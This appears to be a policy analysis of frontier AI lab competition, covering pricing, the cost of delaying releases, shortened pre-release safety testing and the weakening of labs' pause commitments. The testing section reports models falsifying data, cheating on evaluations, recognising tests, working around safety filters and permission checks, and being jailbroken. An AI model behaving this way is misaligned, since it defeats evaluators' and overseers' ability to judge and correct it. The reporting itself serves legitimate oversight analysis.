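Closed labs had room to cut prices in 2025 but rarely did. Weighted by use, the price of a closed model changed in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models, and new versions usually launched at about the same price as their predecessors. The labs were more willing to cut prices in 2026. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, and OpenAI had cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, according to TechCentral.ie.

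Whether a price cut pays for itself depends partly on price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 1.11 by comparing hosts that sold the same open model at different prices. At that figure, a 20% price cut raises use by about 28% and revenue by 2.5%, but the lab also has to serve 28% more requests.

PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, $100 in sales would leave $44 before the price cut. After the cut, sales would be $102.50 and costs would have risen from $56 to about $72, leaving about $31, or 30% less. To keep its profit at $44, the lab would need to reduce its cost per request by nearly a fifth.

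Even this may be too favourable to price cuts, because customers care more about price when several hosts sell an identical product. *State of AI* (2026) compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. At that rate, a 20% cut would reduce revenue by about 19%. This probably overstates the loss, since better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides some of the effect of price.

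Neither estimate covers what happens when a rival has already cut its prices. Matching the cut can then be a lab's better choice, even if it lowers profit, because the lab might lose more by letting customers leave. Labs may also accept lower profits now to grow, and Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that current pricing fits that strategy. It also predicts that cheap open models will push closed labs to lower their mid-range prices, because the customers who most need quality will stay with the top models. The cuts of late 2026 fit this prediction quite well. OpenAI halved the price of its mid-range Sol, while OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of their top models by a fifth. Cheap models from Meta and Amazon add to the pressure on mid-range prices.

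Anthropic's own price cut in November is harder to interpret. The company had described Fable 5's original price as a temporary way to manage limited capacity, according to Forkast, so the cut may mean it had more chips. But its customers had also been complaining about cost for months. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

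### What a 60-day delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough estimate of what a lab loses by holding back a finished model. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is about $184 million a day, or $11.1 billion over 60 days.

Suppose Anthropic has a new flagship ready but holds it for 60 days while continuing to sell its existing models. Daily sales start at the third-quarter average. With the release, sales would have kept growing at the pace between the second and third quarters, about 0.41% a day. The delay saves nothing on computing, because Anthropic has already committed to paying for it. The result depends on what customers do.

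| What happens during the delay | Revenue lost in 60 days |
|---|---|
| The new model would only have replaced sales of the old one | About zero |
| Customers stay, but sales stop growing | $1.5 billion |
| Sales stop growing and rivals take a fifth of existing sales from the first day | $3.7 billion |

The second case assumes that all of Anthropic's growth depends on the new model, which is surely too pessimistic. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve in the third quarter, even after buying $5 billion of expensive short-term computing to keep up, so it might not have been able to serve all the extra customers. But the losses would continue past day 60. By then daily sales would be about $51 million lower than otherwise, and if Anthropic closed that gap steadily over the next 60 days, it would lose roughly another $1.5 billion.

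The company could afford this. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times. Its spending commitments total about $895 billion, but only about $70 billion is due within 12 months, or roughly $11.5 billion per 60 days if the payments are evenly spread. A lab with that much cash could make those payments even if it had no sales for 60 days.

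A delay would be more dangerous if it changed what investors expected. Anthropic's shareholders were talking of a $2 trillion valuation in mid-August, but expectations fell to around $1.5 trillion as quarterly growth slowed. A further 1% fall would reduce the valuation by $15 billion, ten times the lost revenue in the second case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that the company had returned to an operating loss, which gives investors less reason to be patient. A lab with plenty of cash may therefore still feel unable to wait, particularly just before it sells shares.

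### The case that rivalry mainly helps users

Customers have gained a lot from this competition. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. During 2025, the average price paid per token hardly changed, but the median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44, so customers took much of the gain as better models rather than lower prices.

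On this view, safety advocates tend to leave out that a pause keeps prices higher for customers. If the thousandfold decline in price had come 60 days later, customers would have paid about 1.8 times as much at any given date for the same ability. That difference could decide whether a small business or a school used the technology at all.

But that figure is based on the assumption that holding back the newest models delays every price cut by the same amount. Much of the decline came from cheaper open models and from competition among the companies that host them, and both could continue while a frontier lab waited. Most use doesn't involve the best models. In December 2025, at least nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored well below the leader. A lab that holds back its next flagship can also keep cutting the price of its current one. Users would mainly lose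 early access to the new model's abilities and, later, to the cheaper versions that follow from it.

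## What happens to safety testing when a release is hurried?

Outside testers usually get a few days to three weeks with a frontier model before its release, and several have said that a lack of time limited what they could find. It is harder to establish whether competition has reduced the total amount of testing. The best evidence that it has comes from people who described OpenAI's practices in early 2025. Since then, labs have automated much more of their own testing, so a shorter testing period no longer necessarily means less testing.

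### The accounts from 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test new models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester told the newspaper that the approach was "reckless" and that this was a time for more caution (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

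The sources also said that OpenAI was skipping some tests. A lab can test how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon by training it further on specialist material and then testing it again. This takes custom data, outside experts and a lot of computing. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions saved partway through development, instead of the model it released.

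OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said there was no standard requirement for the extra training. Automation could explain why testing took fewer days, but not why OpenAI left out a test it had said it would run.

The six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 are an unusual baseline, though. OpenAI had never tested such a capable model, and for most of that time no rival sold anything comparable. Competition increased as testing times fell, but OpenAI was also learning how to test and releasing models that differed less from their predecessors.

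In 2025, some safety reports also came out after the model's release, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, telling TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. A lab may finish its tests on time and write them up late, so these cases don't show that testing was rushed. But people were using the models before outsiders could check what the labs had tested.

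### How long outside testers had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects the testing times that labs and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table combines the main entries since 2025 from that collection with two from September 2026. Those two come from the labs' system cards, which are the reports on risks and tests that labs publish with their models. METR is a nonprofit that studies what models can do on their own, Apollo Research tests them for deception, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.

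| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
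| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | Three days |

The time outside testers had with models shows no clear trend across the table. METR had about a week with the models released in February 2025, two or three weeks with those released later that year, and two weeks with Mythos 5.1. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but CAISI, its American counterpart, had a week with both. The big drop from GPT-4's six months came before the period the table covers, and in September 2024 METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview.

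The shortest AISI testing window was for Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. That would fit a hurried release, but there is no evidence that Anthropic moved the date. miclchen's list includes only models with a disclosed testing time, so it leaves out GPT-5.2, the release with the best evidence of hurry. Google's only entry is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, and xAI and Meta have none.

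Nearly all these windows are shorter than the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests, which is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. GPT-5 came closest, because METR got access four weeks before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a short window allows basic attempts to break a model's safeguards, which can reveal obvious weaknesses. Longer windows may delay releases, and a lab may change the model so much in 20 business days that the testers' results no longer apply to the version it releases.

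Frequent releases strain outside testers even if no lab shortens the time it gives them. Segreto counted a release about every 8 days. At that rate, testers who got 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) for each model would have three or four to examine at once. Many would be cheaper versions that need less work, but testers are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

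### What testers couldn't find out

A short testing window can leave safety results inconclusive. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's conclusion that, with so little time and so much awareness of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model either way.

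AISI said that limited time had also reduced the depth of its work on how easily people could monitor Astra. It didn't complete its monitoring tests on tasks where the model acts as an agent, which is where monitoring matters most. One test it did finish seems to have been accurate. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside test on a wider set of tasks, later put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. A quick test can be accurate, so the main problem with a short testing period may be that some tests don't get done.

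Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It received a first version of the model 12 days before launch but had less time than that for testing, and it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop.

Hurry can also prevent testers from checking a lab's fixes. Before GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many requests, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI wasn't able to verify the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Lack of time may not have been the reason, but OpenAI could have waited for AISI to repeat the test before releasing the model.

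Some evidence takes time to gather, however many testers a lab has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company's evidence about the new model's behaviour was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used it less. Anthropic didn't think this significantly changed its overall confidence. Still, everyday use can reveal problems too rare or unexpected for a planned test. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

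More time wouldn't solve every problem. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure how long software tasks could get, in human working time, before the model failed half of them. The model cheated so often that the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR (2026) considered neither figure a robust measurement. It needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat, and another week with the same tasks might have left it just as unsure.

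A lab can also leave a tester out for reasons unrelated to speed. Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its September launch, which the Financial Times called a first for a major model. Similar US organisations did get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic gave no reason and that British officials feared American labs were becoming protectionist. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that AISI had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 only weeks earlier. None of this suggests that Anthropic left AISI out to save time.

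### The case that labs test more per day

OpenAI did far more automated testing of Astra than people could do by hand. One part of its search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, roughly what 600 chips could provide running continuously for two weeks. OpenAI also hired four private firms to attack the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. SecureBio and the security company Irregular tested the model's dangerous abilities separately.

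OpenAI looked for misbehaviour by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given earlier models. Astra received 34 serious warnings, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Replaying tasks partly replaces the evidence that builds up slowly through everyday use. But it does not quite reproduce that use, because Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, while models had done so in only 0.76% of the original ones.

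Labs have also added steps that take time, which suggests that speed is not their only concern. An Astra model must now pass tests of whether it stays within its instructions before OpenAI staff can use it, and the company limits internal use at first. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability, TNW (2026) reported, and launched it with restrictions.

Safeguards have become stronger too. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a forty-fold improvement, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. This is good for users, but it means testers need longer to find the remaining weaknesses.

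Suppose a team takes ten minutes on average to find its first jailbreak, and better safeguards raise this to 6.7 hours. If the chance of success stays constant from hour to hour, a team that works three eight-hour days has only about a 3% chance of finding nothing (e^(−24/6.7)). After another forty-fold improvement, that chance rises to 91%, even though a jailbreak still exists. A three-day test that finds nothing would therefore go from strong evidence that no jailbreak exists to very weak evidence.

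Automation can make up for a short testing period if the lab also spends enough on computing. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A well-funded three-day test may therefore be more thorough than a cheap three-week one.

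### How to tell cuts from efficiency

A lab that has become more efficient at testing would complete the same or better tests in fewer days, whereas one that has cut testing because of competition would drop planned tests or leave fixes untested, particularly just after a rival's launch. The most useful comparison would be between a release that a lab brought forward and one that it didn't, with the same testers and similar models. It would require the original launch date, the list of planned tests, the hours and computing power spent on each, and the reason for dropping any.

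Labs sometimes drop tests for reasons other than haste. Anthropic didn't run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models already scored above the best human results on many of them. Scores near the maximum are of little use in judging whether a new model is more capable, so dropping the tests was sensible. But Anthropic now relies more on staff judgment and internal measures, many of them secret.

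If problems found after release became more common or more serious as testing times fell, that would also suggest labs were missing things they used to catch. The comparison would have to account for how many people use each model and how hard they try to break it. Small mistakes are weaker evidence. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after launch because it had configured the tests wrongly, but it could have made the same error without a deadline.

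Labs publish too little information to support these comparisons. The testing periods they disclose are mostly for outside testers, although the labs do most of the testing themselves. The published figures also mix days of access with days of work, so even OpenAI and METR gave different figures for o3. METR based most of its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, so its ten days with the model were only part of the work.

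Outside testers can't always publish what they learn. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR from publishing any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Testers could learn more if their access didn't depend on a launch date. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. The project examined the speed of Anthropic's research, not whether the company had cut its testing. But an embedded evaluator with similar access could see a lab's test plan before a rival's launch and check which tests the lab still ran afterwards.

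## What have the labs promised, and how have the promises changed?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a framework that links dangerous abilities to safeguards, but the frameworks differ a lot on when the company must stop. Anthropic started with a plain pledge to pause, but since February 2026 its policy has required it to delay a dangerous model only if the company is clearly ahead of its rivals, or if those rivals all have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched. OpenAI and Google also let rivals' conduct affect their own requirements.

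### What each framework requires

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the 2025 frameworks of the other four companies. Those four can revise their frameworks at any time, so their entries apply only to the versions dated here.

| Lab and version | Example of a threshold | What must happen | Must the lab pause? | Competitor clause | Who can amend it |
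|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of AI development, alignment tests, public risk reports | Only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals | Yes | The board, after consulting a trust that appoints most directors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: real help for novices making known biological or chemical weapons. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Yes | OpenAI's leadership, under board oversight |
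| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially speeds up AI progress | Tighter security, and an approved safety argument before release | Release must wait for approval, but there is no firm duty to stop training | Yes | Google |
| Meta, February 2025 | Critical: the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic attack | High: no release. Critical: no further development | Yes, at Critical | Not explicitly | Meta |
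| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions about weapons | Better safeguards before release | No general duty to stop training | Not explicitly | xAI |

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level is much higher. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. But Anthropic's lower threshold doesn't make its policy stricter, because Anthropic can pass it and keep training, whereas OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level if the company hasn't defined adequate safeguards.

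OpenAI's halt also ends once the company has written a standard and met it. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as critical for cybersecurity, the highest level, and then released it with restrictions, so reaching that level evidently led to safeguards rather than a lasting halt.

Meta's framework has no explicit competitor clause, but the word "uniquely" could have a similar effect. If a rival already sells a model that enables the same attack, Meta could conclude that its own model doesn't uniquely enable it and so isn't Critical.

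Google moved towards conditional promises a year before Anthropic did. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google said it would pause development or deployment, or add further protocols, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them. Anthropic's version 3.0 has much the same structure but drew far more criticism, probably because Anthropic had originally promised more.

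### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In its first framework, a draft from December 2023, OpenAI said it wouldn't release a model that still scored High after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored Critical. The company added its competitor clause in April 2025, the same month the Financial Times reported that it had shortened its safety tests.

The clause applies when another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, such as biological weapons, if it meets all of these conditions:

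- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because OpenAI can't use the clause without announcing it. Until it announces a change, outsiders can hold it to the original requirements.

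A promise to stay above a rival's level of safeguards gives little protection when that level is low. Suppose three labs have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and one releases a model with safeguards rated 2. If the other two both have a clause like OpenAI's, each could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the third. The average would fall from 8 to about 2.7, mostly because of the two labs that followed their rules.

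The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and that judgment is hardest to make fairly just after a rival's launch. A second source of dangerous help would add more risk than it may seem to, because attackers would have two systems to try, and OpenAI's would still be available if the rival or a government later fixed or withdrew the first.

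### The Seoul commitments and the OpenAI Charter

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab now known as Z.ai. Each agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

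This pause pledge has no competitor clause, and as written it is stricter than most of the companies' own frameworks. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce them. The signatories were due to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and xAI had only a draft by then. The commitments have no end date, so Anthropic is still a signatory. It could argue that its revised policy is compatible with them because they let each company decide which risks are intolerable, though that would be a generous reading of a promise not to build a model whose risks the company can't control.

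The OpenAI Charter, from 2018, goes further than any of the frameworks. In it, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

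This promise is the reverse of a competitor clause, since a rival's progress would make OpenAI hold back more. If every leading lab made the same promise and believed the others, none would have a reason to race. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, as former OpenAI staff founded it with safety as its stated purpose. OpenAI has never invoked the promise, and in 2026 it twice launched a model on the same day as Anthropic.

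### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the central promise as a pledge to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

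Anthropic took the details seriously enough to report small lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also relaxed the rule by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six so that teams wouldn't have to rush.

The pledge was always somewhat conditional. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2026 it wrote that its old policy had applied "without regard to" what other developers did, which made the policy sound stricter than it was.

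Anthropic then loosened two requirements shortly before it first needed ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. The standard already excluded threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders and from any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month.

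Anthropic's reasoning about insiders was fairly good. The danger at ASL-3 comes from many people having access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to give them that access than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. But Anthropic could have made the same argument a year earlier. A company that settles the details of a safeguard just before it has to comply is under pressure to choose requirements it can meet. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which contained the new exclusion, still included the main promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

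On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed another threshold, the one for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling that out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier lab should do. The two differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that every lab make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. Each lab should also be able to stop its own staff, including the chief executive, from misusing the model. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the findings. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could complete them all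 and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also sets public goals, which the company describes as targets to grade itself against rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. A goal like this can speed up safety work, but missing it wouldn't stop a model's release.

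Four updates followed by July. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the board, the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had set this at weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new threshold includes weapons with comparable consequences, but the model must now also be able to replace a kind of specialist of whom perhaps only hundreds exist. The change could therefore make the threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on the model.

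### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of version 3.4 contains Anthropic's remaining commitments about rivals. Both situations that require a delay involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence required | Must Anthropic delay? | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, both development and deployment as needed | When Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
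| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every one of them can make a strong safety argument | Yes, both as needed | When Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

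If Anthropic is ahead, its duty to delay can end when a rival catches up, even if the model is no safer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading US labs are often only a few months apart. A pause based on Anthropic's lead would therefore probably last a few months at most, which is long enough to finish safeguards that are nearly ready but not to solve a hard research problem.

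The commitment to match careful rivals has a different weakness, since a single careless lab cancels it. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all four can is about 41% (0.8⁴), and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one. The labs share so little about their safeguards that Anthropic might not get this evidence even if all four were careful.

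Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to delay when rivals are close and at least one is careless, although commercial pressure is strongest then. It also doesn't require a delay when Anthropic can't tell which situation it is in, which Anthropic expects to happen often.

Anthropic could still choose to stop. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals would anyway, it must publish that reasoning, compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to get governments to act. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect, because it sets the rival's safeguards as a minimum. Anthropic's clause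 requires a fuller public explanation but doesn't forbid the company from being less careful than its rivals.

### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

In a share-sale filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, on which these commitments depend. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filing with the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. In that report, Anthropic said it didn't think Mythos 5.2 itself had crossed the threshold, though it wasn't certain.

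The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. Including expected acceleration makes sense, since test results show a faster pace only after the research behind it is done. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic withheld some of them as commercially sensitive.

It isn't clear whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Nobody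 can measure AI progress well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a pledge that depends on the difference leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

Anthropic had also revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under the July version, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If AI tools only keep research from slowing, that no longer meets the threshold, however much they contribute. The change is defensible, because Anthropic wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and it probably didn't affect the July result, since the company's indicators showed progress speeding up. But the definition changed three times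 in five months (in February, April and July), which makes the threshold a poor basis for a promise to stop.

The November finding probably didn't require Anthropic to pause. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead has two conditions. Anthropic might meet the first, which is that it will "imminently develop" a highly capable model. The second is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI and Google both released flagship models within nine days of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did delay the start of training on its next model, but described this as a proactive step, not a duty under the policy. The finding does require the company to carry out its own safety plans. It must also get a full external review if it withholds important information from its next risk report.

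Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy, which would keep humans in charge of developing its frontier models.

### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need the trust's consent. The trust's real power is appointing four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

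All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months, founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees. The founders also have a lot to gain from a launch, since each has a stake worth more than $20 billion. They may still care more about safety than money, but the trust's structure doesn't guarantee it.

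California's SB 53 slightly limits labs' freedom to change their promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change. Anthropic meets this requirement through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A company can weaken a framework the law covers without anyone's permission, as long as it justifies the change.

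### The case for the revision

Anthropic mainly argues that one company's pause may leave the world less safe. If a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research or influence policy. The company calls this a collective action problem, in which each lab's safety depends on what the others do. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

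The other argument is that Anthropic might have been unable to keep the old promise. The strictest security standard from the research institute RAND is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers the standard impossible to meet at present, and thinks that meeting it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. That is a fair point, because quietly weakening the standard would have misled more people than openly revising it did.

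Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, also wrote the 2024 Carnegie paper that described if-then commitments and suggested an escape clause. He joined the company after it made its original pledge. He now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that the company isn't bound to meet. Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests lend his position some support, because a lab facing an automatic stop could easily have read the results as below the threshold. Without such a stop, staff have less to lose by reporting that a model is dangerous.

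The argument about the least careful labs is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A lab that stopped for two years might well lose its staff, customers and influence. But on the estimates given earlier, Anthropic could withstand a 60-day delay. It could have kept a firm promise to wait for two or three months and made only longer pauses depend on what rivals did. Instead, version 3.0 removed the fixed duty to pause, even for a short time. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals pressed ahead, hadn't yet arisen.

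### The case against it

The most detailed criticism comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, whose reading of the share prospectus appeared earlier, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published under the pseudonym thezvi. He gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but thinks it still broke them. People had relied on those promises in making important decisions, and they now have less reason to trust the next one. He also expects the change to make agreements harder, both between labs and between labs and governments, because the other labs have an easy excuse not to commit if the lab best known for caution won't.

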